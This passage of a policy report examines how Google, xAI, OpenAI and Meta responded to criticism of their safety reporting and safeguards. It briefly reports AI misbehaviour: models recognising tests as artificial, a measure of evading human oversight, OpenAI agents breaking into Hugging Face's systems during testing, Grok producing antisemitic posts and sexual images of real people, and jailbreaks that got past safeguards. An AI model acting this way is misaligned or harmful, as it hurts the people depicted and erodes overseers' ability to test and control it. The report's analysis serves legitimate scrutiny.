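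Isaac and Larter write that Google has worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". That sentence leaves out when the testing takes place, so it is consistent with the institute having received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did.

By autumn 2026 British testers' access to new models no longer depended on the companies alone. According to reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The reports did not name Google, but Google was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for testing models before release, as it said when it announced Argon.

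On 12 October, the day before Argon's general release, Narayan, the British AI minister, said that UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, naming Argon among them. In January he had refused to say which companies gave the institute early access. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. Asked whether the access would last, he told reporters that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

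So UK AISI had Argon before the public did, though perhaps not before the first defenders. The minister's "now" also suggests the work was still under way the day before the launch. Early results may have reached Google in time to affect the decision to release, but the evaluation probably wasn't finished by then.

### Which dangerous thresholds Google says its models reached

Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets a lower alert threshold for each level, meant to give warning before a model can reach that level between two rounds of tests.

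A model reaches the critical level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Experts who tried to extract help from the model found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information, and that its answers lacked the detail and correct order of steps an attacker would need. Its answers on nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers rated its potential for misuse in the radiological and nuclear fields "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. xAI, by comparison, had not tested Grok 4 for nuclear dangers.

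Google also used a laboratory trial with human beginners, a kind of evidence xAI has not published. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside firm, randomly assigned novices either to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or to the internet alone, and measured their performance on physical laboratory tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google writes that its evidence as a whole, including this trial, does not show that Gemini 3 Pro would help such an attacker enough to matter. Google did not publish the trial's figures, and the results were preliminary and came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro.

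The alert threshold is more open to doubt. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card is dated 1 August 2025, had set off the alert for these weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, though it scored no worse on the Virology Capabilities Test, within statistical error, and did better on a benchmark of laboratory biology. The framework had changed. In September 2025 Google replaced it with a third version, which it describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the new version.

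Google's case for the change is reasonable, since a model can know a lot of virology without being able to guide a beginner through the work, and its experts found that weakness. Google also disclosed the change and kept its safeguards in place. But it changed the threshold eight weeks before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, which might have crossed the old one, and it did not publish how the model would have scored under the old rules. xAI's move from "highest concern" to "sub-threshold" raised the same problem, and xAI explained it much less.

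For hacking, Gemini 3 Pro stayed above the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed. Google tests its models on twelve challenges at the level of an experienced professional, and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of its attempts (75 in this case). Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, against six for the Gemini 2.5 models, though Google had also given it better tools, including web search. Because few of the old challenges remained unsolved, Google had commissioned thirteen harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them in full. Google called this result preliminary, but relied mainly on it to conclude that the model was below the critical level for hacking.

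Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* quotes Google's summary, in which the company "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching the critical levels for hacking and for biological weapons. The same goes for a new measure of whether a model could evade human oversight, which is a "tracked capability level", a category Google added to its framework in April 2026. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approved of the addition but thought the framework still relied on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

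The test results may also be getting harder to trust. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified a test as artificial, though it saw no sign that the model underperformed on purpose. Mowshowitz reports that Argon does this much more often and that the effect on its results is unclear.

### What protects Gemini against misuse

The Gemini 3 Pro report gives much less detail on safeguards than on capabilities. Google writes that its protections "may include" filters on users' requests and training that steers answers towards its safety rules. SpaceXAI later used similarly hedged wording in the Grok 4.5 card. Google adds that internal and external red teams keep testing the protections against jailbreaks. Google gives no figure for how many dangerous requests got through, so on the published evidence Gemini 3 Pro falls short of the fifth grade on the scale used here, a working safeguard.

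Google does explain its rule for refusals, and the rule is better suited to stopping careful attackers than xAI's was in 2025. xAI's models refused when a user showed clear intent to cause harm. Google's models are meant to refuse when the answer would give concrete help with an attack, whatever the user says. They may give generic or textbook information, and they may discuss known software flaws or offensive security in general if the answer adds little to what is easy to find online. Under this rule, the model should refuse a plain request for the steps to make a nerve agent even when the user gives no reason. But Google also allows answers for educational, research and defensive purposes, and an attacker can claim any of those.

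Android Authority reported that the security firm Aim Intelligence had soon got past Gemini 3's safeguards and obtained instructions for dangerous weapons. The demonstration shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that UK AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The department added that protection still varied between companies, but it did not say how Google compared.

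Google cited the need for stronger safeguards as a reason to delay Argon's general release. It listed four areas to strengthen first: misuse, attempts to hijack the model through the material it reads, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the sealed environments in which the model runs. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* also quotes the company's plan to give trusted defenders a version "without cyber guardrails". At general release 13 days later, Google said it would open that programme to hundreds more partners. The restriction on hacking help therefore depends on both filters and Google's vetting of the people who get the version without them.

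Google says it uses several layers of protection. It trains the model to refuse, runs separate classifiers on requests and answers, probes the model's internal state, and monitors its reasoning. After launch, it looks for signs of deliberate misuse and can act against the accounts responsible. Mowshowitz calls these the standard protections for a leading developer, but he wanted more detail and thinks Google withheld it to protect trade secrets.

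Unlike the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter of about eight pages on how well the misuse safeguards work. Google tests whether they cover the dangerous requests they should catch, separately for hacking and for weapons, and then how well they withstand jailbreaks. This is the kind of evidence the fifth grade calls for, and the jailbreak tests address the objection Stein-Perlman raised against xAI's first card, but it is still the company's own account. Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because Google often gave scores without the context needed to interpret them. He also accuses Google of switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example of this concerns flattery of users, not misuse, and he thinks Google's practical decisions about releases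 have been reasonable so far.

### Google's own reasons for the changes

Google has not credited the letter with any of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it contains more essential information than earlier cards because developers who build on the model will find it useful. Isaac and Larter do not mention the letter either. Google says in the Argon report that it expanded its reporting because the abilities of frontier models are advancing quickly, which "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public".

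A company would rarely admit to giving way to a campaign group, so Google's silence proves little. The dates are more informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google began offering that mode to subscribers and four weeks before the letter. Google had therefore already started to publish a card with a new release, perhaps because of the criticism in April or PauseAI's protest in June, or because its staff had caught up. The new framework came out only 24 days after the letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted a revision that added a new area of risk.

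The letter more plausibly led Google to name its testers. Google had kept the names out of its model cards through the spring, but it gave four to TIME on the day the letter appeared and repeated all four at its next major launch. This was also the easiest change for Google to make. New legal duties in Europe and California may explain some of the other changes. By the time Argon came out, Hassabis, the recipient of the parliamentarians' letter, had stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind.

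## US lawmakers and xAI: Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

The American lawmakers who wrote about Grok between July 2025 and March 2026 were reacting to harm that anyone with an X account could see, whereas the British legislators who wrote to Google were worried about a model that had not visibly hurt anybody. Grok had publicly praised Hitler, and six months later users were getting it to undress real people, some of them children, in photographs.

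Both episodes bear on whether criticism produces safeguards, although neither involved help with a weapon. xAI controls hateful posts, sexual images and weapons advice with much the same tools (the system prompt, filters and trained refusals), and the same managers decide how much effort to put into them. Because the harm was public, outsiders could check within hours whether a fix worked. In January 2026 xAI faced letters, national blocks and regulators within about two weeks, which allows a rough comparison of what each achieved.

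### The posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved" Grok "significantly". Over that holiday weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the new instructions also directed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased.

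On 8 July the @grok account, which answers users on X, praised Hitler for hours, called itself "MechaHitler" and mocked people with Jewish surnames. It also gave one user suggestions for breaking into another user's house and assaulting him.

xAI reacted the same day. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company said it was deleting posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It paused the account's replies that evening. On 12 July it apologised for what it called "horrific behavior" and gave a technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* summarises. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the chatbot had added a set of old instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours.

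xAI found the cause by running experiments on the instructions. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines it blamed. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to answer an extremist in the extremist's own voice. xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt on GitHub.

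Twenty members of the House of Representatives, all but one of them Democrats, wrote to Musk on 10 July, and Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office published the letter the next day in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). By then xAI had paused Grok's account, though the lawmakers complained that countless posts were still up. The lawmakers may have hastened xAI's explanation of 12 July, since their first question was what the company had changed, but journalists and users were asking the same thing. The better-known Senate letter came too late to have prompted any of these fixes.

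### What Rosen and Lankford asked, and whom xAI answered

Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, led that letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). It bears the date 21 July and the names of 14 senators and two members of the House. They called xAI's failure to take reasonable measures "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic" and set a deadline of 11 August for answers to five questions:

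1. What does xAI do to stop its models promoting hate speech, including in the choice of training data?
2. Which safety tests does it complete before it releases an update to the public?
3. Did it follow a different process for the update of 14 May 2025, after which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial?
4. Did it follow a different process for the update of 4 July?
5. Did tests before either update show signs of antisemitism, and if so, why did xAI release it?

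The second question is close to the one Marks had asked a few days earlier, but lawmakers can question officials and executives at hearings. The third, about which checks xAI had put in place, was more awkward for the company. In May, Grok had written that it was sceptical that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. Less than eight weeks later, a change that xAI says it did not intend reached the public through the prompt. Either xAI had not built the checks, or they did not cover the code responsible, or they failed.

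xAI answered the House letter in August. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the posts came from an "unintended update" and were "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider, which obtained her reply. She said that the fault lay only in the software connecting Grok to X and that the underlying model was unaffected. xAI had deleted the instructions, shared information about the bot publicly and added tests before releases. Only the tests went beyond what xAI had announced on 12 July, and outsiders could not see them. Tom Suozzi, the New York Democrat who had led the House letter with Gottheimer and Don Bacon, said he was encouraged by such a thorough response.

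The senators had less success. At a hearing later in 2025, Sen. Jacky Rosen said that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. The Grok 4 model card, which xAI dated nine days after the senators' deadline, does describe some of the tests they asked about in their second question, but it gives no score for antisemitism.

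The behaviour was probably unintended, since xAI withdrew the update within a day and would not have wanted Grok to call itself MechaHitler just before a launch. But the old line about offending politically correct people closely resembles one that xAI had deliberately added to the public prompt a few days earlier. After the repair, The Decoder reports, the prompt still told Grok to avoid simply echoing consensus views and always to assume bias in the media. The accident explains how the old instructions returned, but not why xAI kept writing similar new ones.

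On the scale used in this report, xAI's response counts as a statement and a document (the prompt it published). xAI also said it had a block on hate speech, but gave no evidence of how well it worked.

### The images of January 2026

xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users on X in December 2025, according to a lawsuit that Virginia later filed. Users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok in a few words to undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. Vergnolle, who has studied the case under European law, puts the number of child abuse images that users made and spread on X at 23,000 or more (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

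X at first held users responsible, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The table lists X's later steps alongside the pressure on the company.

| January 2026 | Pressure | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Press reports and public outcry | Warned users against making illegal content |
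| 9 January | Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | Limited image features on X to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | No new limit known |
| By 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X | No new limit known |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Late that day, announced limits on image editing for all users |
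| 16 January | California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | No new limit known |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation into X | No new limit known |

Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, all Democrats, wrote to the heads of Apple and Google rather than to Musk. The two companies could remove X and Grok from their app stores, and the senators argued that both apps were breaking the stores' rules. Luján had also signed the Rosen letter, which xAI ignored. The senators' letter and X's first limit came on the same day, so the letter probably did not cause the limit. *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by OPB, presents the limit as a response to the bans and investigations, but the first ban came a day later. Public anger and regulators' early inquiries are more likely explanations.

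The first limit was also weak, since paying users could carry on as before. Virginia later complained that X had "simply made that generation profitable". X could argue that subscribers are easier to identify than anonymous users, which might deter some people, but that would not help the person in the picture.

The second limit mattered more. xAI said it would now reject requests for sexualised images of real people, such as edits that put someone in a bikini, and would block such images wherever they are illegal. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) dates the announcement to late on Wednesday 14 January. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had made his investigation public that morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI may already have been working on the change,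 since two countries had blocked Grok over the weekend. Ofcom could also fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Bonta's cease-and-desist letter, which gave xAI five days to respond, came two days after the limit, so it can't have prompted the change.

### What still worked after the limits

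A month later Bonta was still trying to confirm that the conduct had stopped. He said in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content. Reuters reporters also tested Grok, which still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

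Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, that people openly traded jailbreaks for the image limits, and that Musk's companies were slow to close the gaps. Ofcom, however, says xAI also restricted the separate Grok service to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. Both accounts could be right if the restriction did not always work or covered only some countries. Virginia has not yet had to prove its claims, and the Associated Press notes that the state relied heavily on news reports.

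xAI, whose newest name is SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it also says that it takes action against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police.

Virginia quotes instructions that xAI had published for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. xAI's 2025 refusal policy for text also relied on assuming good intent. That approach has some merit for a chemistry question but makes much less sense for pictures of real people, because an image that undresses someone harms that person whatever the user intended.

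Staffing may also explain part of the failure. Vergnolle writes that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team "supposedly" consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while the service was growing towards more than 80 million monthly users. If that is right, those few people were responsible for preventing all kinds of major harm, including the dangers that Marks and Barak had raised in July.

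### Where the legal cases stand

By early December 2026 no authority had fined X or xAI over the images.

Ofcom has come closest to a decision in Britain. It said in a 14 October update that it had finished gathering evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the Online Safety Act. It is examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how moderators handled the reports. If Ofcom finds grounds for a breach, it must send X a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. It had not yet sent a provisional view.

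The investigation has already led X and xAI to change their services. Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could still reach some pornography on X. X corrected this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case. xAI also stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images with the separate Grok service, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with British users. Barak had criticised the companions in July 2025 because he was worried about emotional dependence, which the new limits do not address.

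The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission did fine X €120 million, but for breaching transparency rules. The American government is backing Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Since 2023, the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings and fined three companies under the act (inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*), so X may wait a long time for a result.

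European legislators moved faster than the investigators. An EU ban on "nudifier" tools, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect in the first week of December 2026. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the outrage over Grok prompted the ban. The Commission also asked Apple and Google how their app stores protect people from such tools, a question similar to the one the three American senators had asked them eleven months earlier.

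Bonta's investigation in California has produced no public result. Two other Democratic attorneys general, Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, sued SpaceX, X and related companies on 23 November 2026 under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order barring further violations. Three teenagers from Tennessee had already filed a class action in March (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

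### Letters or threats?

xAI could move quickly in both episodes partly because the first repairs were easy. Its engineers could delete a few lines from a prompt, pause an account or put a feature behind a paywall in an afternoon. Journalists and users were also repeating the offending requests every hour, as few people do with questions about nerve agents, so the company could not claim success without somebody checking.

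In July, xAI paused Grok's replies before anyone had blocked Grok or opened a case. The posts were embarrassing X, Musk's own network, and xAI was about to launch Grok 4, which gave the company enough reason to act without a legal threat. That pressure stopped the offending posts, but it faded when the news moved on, and the senators who wrote two weeks later got no reply.

In January, embarrassment seems to have led xAI to introduce the paywall, but the company imposed limits on all users only after blocks and investigations had begun. This sequence suggests that threats had more effect than embarrassment, but it doesn't prove it, because public anger was also growing every day.

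Where xAI made its changes is better evidence of its motives. The company said it would block sexualised images of real people in places where they are illegal, and it applied its later limits on pornography and companion chatbots to users in Britain. If critics had persuaded xAI that these features were harmful, it would have had little reason to limit the changes to certain places. This suggests that xAI was mostly trying to satisfy particular authorities.

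Fear of a fine does not explain every change, however. A gap in the act left Ofcom without the power to investigate how the separate Grok service makes illegal images, but xAI restricted that service after Ofcom raised the matter. xAI more likely cooperated because the same regulator was investigating its sister company, X, than because Ofcom knew the product and kept raising the issue. Ofcom is also describing its own success, and xAI has not said publicly why it made the changes.

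It is harder to judge whether the threat of removal from the app stores influenced xAI. Apple and Google may have pressed the company in private. Ofcom was still referring to the Grok app in October, so the senators did not get a lasting removal.

### Grok in federal networks

The American government could also influence xAI as a customer. Unlike most buyers, a government is responsible for the people a misused model might hurt, and it can write safeguards into a contract. Several groups of lawmakers urged it to use that power.

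The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract within a week of the antisemitic posts. On 18 July 2025, ten Jewish House Democrats led by Laura Friedman wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Rep. Laura Friedman's office, *Rep. Friedman Leads Jewish House Members Demanding Answers on $200M Pentagon Contract*, 2025). They asked whether Musk could alter the Pentagon's version of Grok on his own, what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited the model. The second question was a good one because xAI had by then blamed an unauthorised or unintended change twice in two months.

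In September 2025, at the hearing where she complained about xAI's silence, Rosen raised the posts with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. She cited a WIRED report that the White House had pressed the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to approve Grok. When she asked him to promise that agencies would not use AI that promotes antisemitism, he promised only to carry out the president's order that the government buy "truth-seeking and accurate" models. He said the posts she described were neither truth-seeking nor accurate.

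The January images prompted a second round of letters. On 9 February 2026 Jon Ossoff of Georgia and five other Democratic senators asked Hegseth which rules governed the Defense Department's use of AI, what would stop Grok from producing racist or sexual content on the department's networks, and how the department protected data (Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon's use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism*). The same month a coalition of more than 30 civic groups asked the White House budget office, for the third time, to suspend Grok across the federal government, arguing that xAI's conduct was "patently incompatible" with the administration's own rules for buying AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to the Pentagon in March. Hegseth does not appear to have answered any of these letters publicly, and the government did not suspend Grok.

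Official use of Grok grew instead. By late October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were using Grok to some degree. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a "High" authorisation under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. This would make it easier for other agencies to adopt Grok, but the authorisation concerns the security of government data, so xAI could earn it without improving any safeguard against misuse.

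FedScoop also reports that Grok has struggled to win over workers elsewhere. That is mildly encouraging for the critics, though employees may simply prefer other tools. The administration's enthusiasm for Grok probably mattered more than any letter. In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin, who had signed the Friedman letter, and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump about reports that he had spent hours in the Oval Office consulting Grok, with Musk present, on matters including the capture of Venezuela's president. They asked for a briefing by 11 November.

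## OpenAI and Meta under the same complaints

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI and Meta also released models with late, thin or missing safety reports, and drew some of the same complaints as Google. OpenAI had scored highest when Wang and colleagues graded how well companies had kept the White House commitments, and it usually published a system card with a major model, while Meta was better known for releasing models that anyone could download and alter. If a reputation for safety makes a company more responsive to critics, OpenAI should have changed more than Meta did.

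### Deep Research

In early February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. At first, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. In *We're in Deep Research*, written at the launch, one commentator complained that OpenAI had published no system card or account of any adversarial testing, and had not explained why. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had issued a safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model than the full o3 on which Deep Research was based, but it had apparently not used Deep Research in the tests. The commentator thought releasing Deep Research this way went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments.

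OpenAI had promised a system card for Deep Research, but only when it released the tool to cheaper "Plus" accounts. A Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked whether OpenAI assumed its most expensive subscribers posed no risk.

OpenAI published the card on 25 February, the day it began offering the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month (Willison, 2025), so the critics probably didn't speed up publication. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the first launch. If so, it already had most of the results during the 22 days it withheld them. OpenAI rated the tool "medium" for weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, the highest rating its rules allowed for a released model. That makes the delay harder to excuse, although a few thousand words take some time to write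 and the initial price of $200 a month limited the number of users.

By August 2025, TIME was contrasting Deep Research with GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches, which had come with a safety report on the same day. OpenAI had also published system cards before Deep Research, so this was a return to its usual practice.

### GPT-4.1

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at software developers, and said it would not publish a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

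When the trade publication CyberScoop asked for more information, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to two texts (*Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*). The first was OpenAI's newly revised safety framework, which concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous threshold not covered by an earlier report. The second was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would give priority to testing models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The post closely matches the scope of the original White House pledge, so OpenAI had a fair defence on the wording.

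The argument is also partly right about safety, because a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already on sale, as long as the weaker model's safeguards are about as good. Someone who wants help with a crime may prefer a slightly less capable model that refuses less often, and without a report outsiders can't tell which model that is.

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, compared GPT-4.1 with the older GPT-4o. It built a chatbot that acted as a financial adviser, gave it eleven security rules, and ran the same instructions on both models. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, but rewriting them from scratch did, which took four to five hours. The test measured how well a business can keep its chatbot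 to its job, not whether the model would help with a weapon, and SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults. Still, a safety report might have contained this sort of comparison. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI was presenting it as a successor to GPT-4o.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made a narrower complaint. He wanted OpenAI to admit more clearly that it had backed away from an earlier commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, and he thought it better for a company to drop a promise than to keep it on paper and ignore it.

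In the revised framework, OpenAI also stopped testing before release for persuasion, one of the four risks it had rated for Deep Research two months earlier. It said it would deal with influence campaigns by investigating them and tightening its licence terms. OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new version.

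OpenAI did not change its position on GPT-4.1, and it later added the model to ChatGPT, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports. Its later safety reporting went further than its argument for exempting GPT-4.1 required. When it updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI issued an addendum to the earlier card with new safety scores, including tests for signs of psychosis and for emotional dependence. In July 2026 it published a separate document for a new set of voice models, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI never withdrew the exemption, so it is unclear from these releases whether it would now report on another model like GPT-4.1.

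### The Midas Project's complaint

Since January 2026, critics have been able to cite a law as well as voluntary pledges. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Each company still writes its own framework, but it can now be fined for breaking it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the first week of February. *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats it as the company's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models at this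 level from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said it needed those safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not combine the two. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card.

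This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document announcing the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. It also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing long tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. However, OpenAI did run tests and disclose its reading. By being cautious enough to rate the model "High" without proof, it also gave critics an argument they would not have had against a less cautious company.

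Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent breach embarrassing because the law requires so little, roughly that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The first test of the law has led to a dispute over a phrase, but no publicly known penalty, finding or new safeguard.

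### The senators' demands

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gave critics an actual intrusion to ask about, and some of them had the power to investigate it.

On 21 August, before the senators wrote, OpenAI said publicly that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law in 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert's view that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors and help the company look responsible to regulators and investors. Both motives are plausible, but OpenAI still reversed its public position, and it did so after an incident that it could not dismiss as a matter of wording.

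On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for details of the attack and of "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that week. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

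OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, answered that the company had already investigated the incident at length and published a detailed report. This reasonably answered the part of Hawley's request about Hugging Face but did not address the other incidents. No published report could satisfy Van Hollen, who wanted officials to see information for themselves. It is unclear whether either senator had obtained anything more by December.

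On 6 October an OpenAI executive told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company's response to another breach had been "not good enough". Such admissions are rarer than written statements, perhaps because a witness has to answer follow-up questions in person. It is not clear what OpenAI changed as a result of the hearing.

OpenAI answered its critics far more reliably than xAI did, and its reputation probably mattered most here. It pointed journalists to the relevant passages, disputed the Midas Project's reading point by point and replied to the senators the same day. Yet its answers mostly defended what it had already done. Critics drew most of their material from OpenAI's own documents, and OpenAI then claimed the right to say what those documents meant. Criticism of this kind can lead a company to write more carefully without leading it to do more testing or add protections.

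### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta had much less of a reputation to defend when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Safety researchers criticised its brief model card, but Nolan records no answer from the company. When Meta released its next full generation a year later, its documents had changed a great deal.

| Model | Available | Safety report | Report delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Short model card | Unclear |
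| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Summary at launch; full report dated 28 April | 20 days for the full report |
| Muse Spark, "Contemplating" mode | Gradually after 8 April 2026 | Separate report | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Full report dated 9 July | None apparent |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | None confirmed | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | None confirmed | Unclear |
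| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Model card at launch; full report promised | None apparent for the card |

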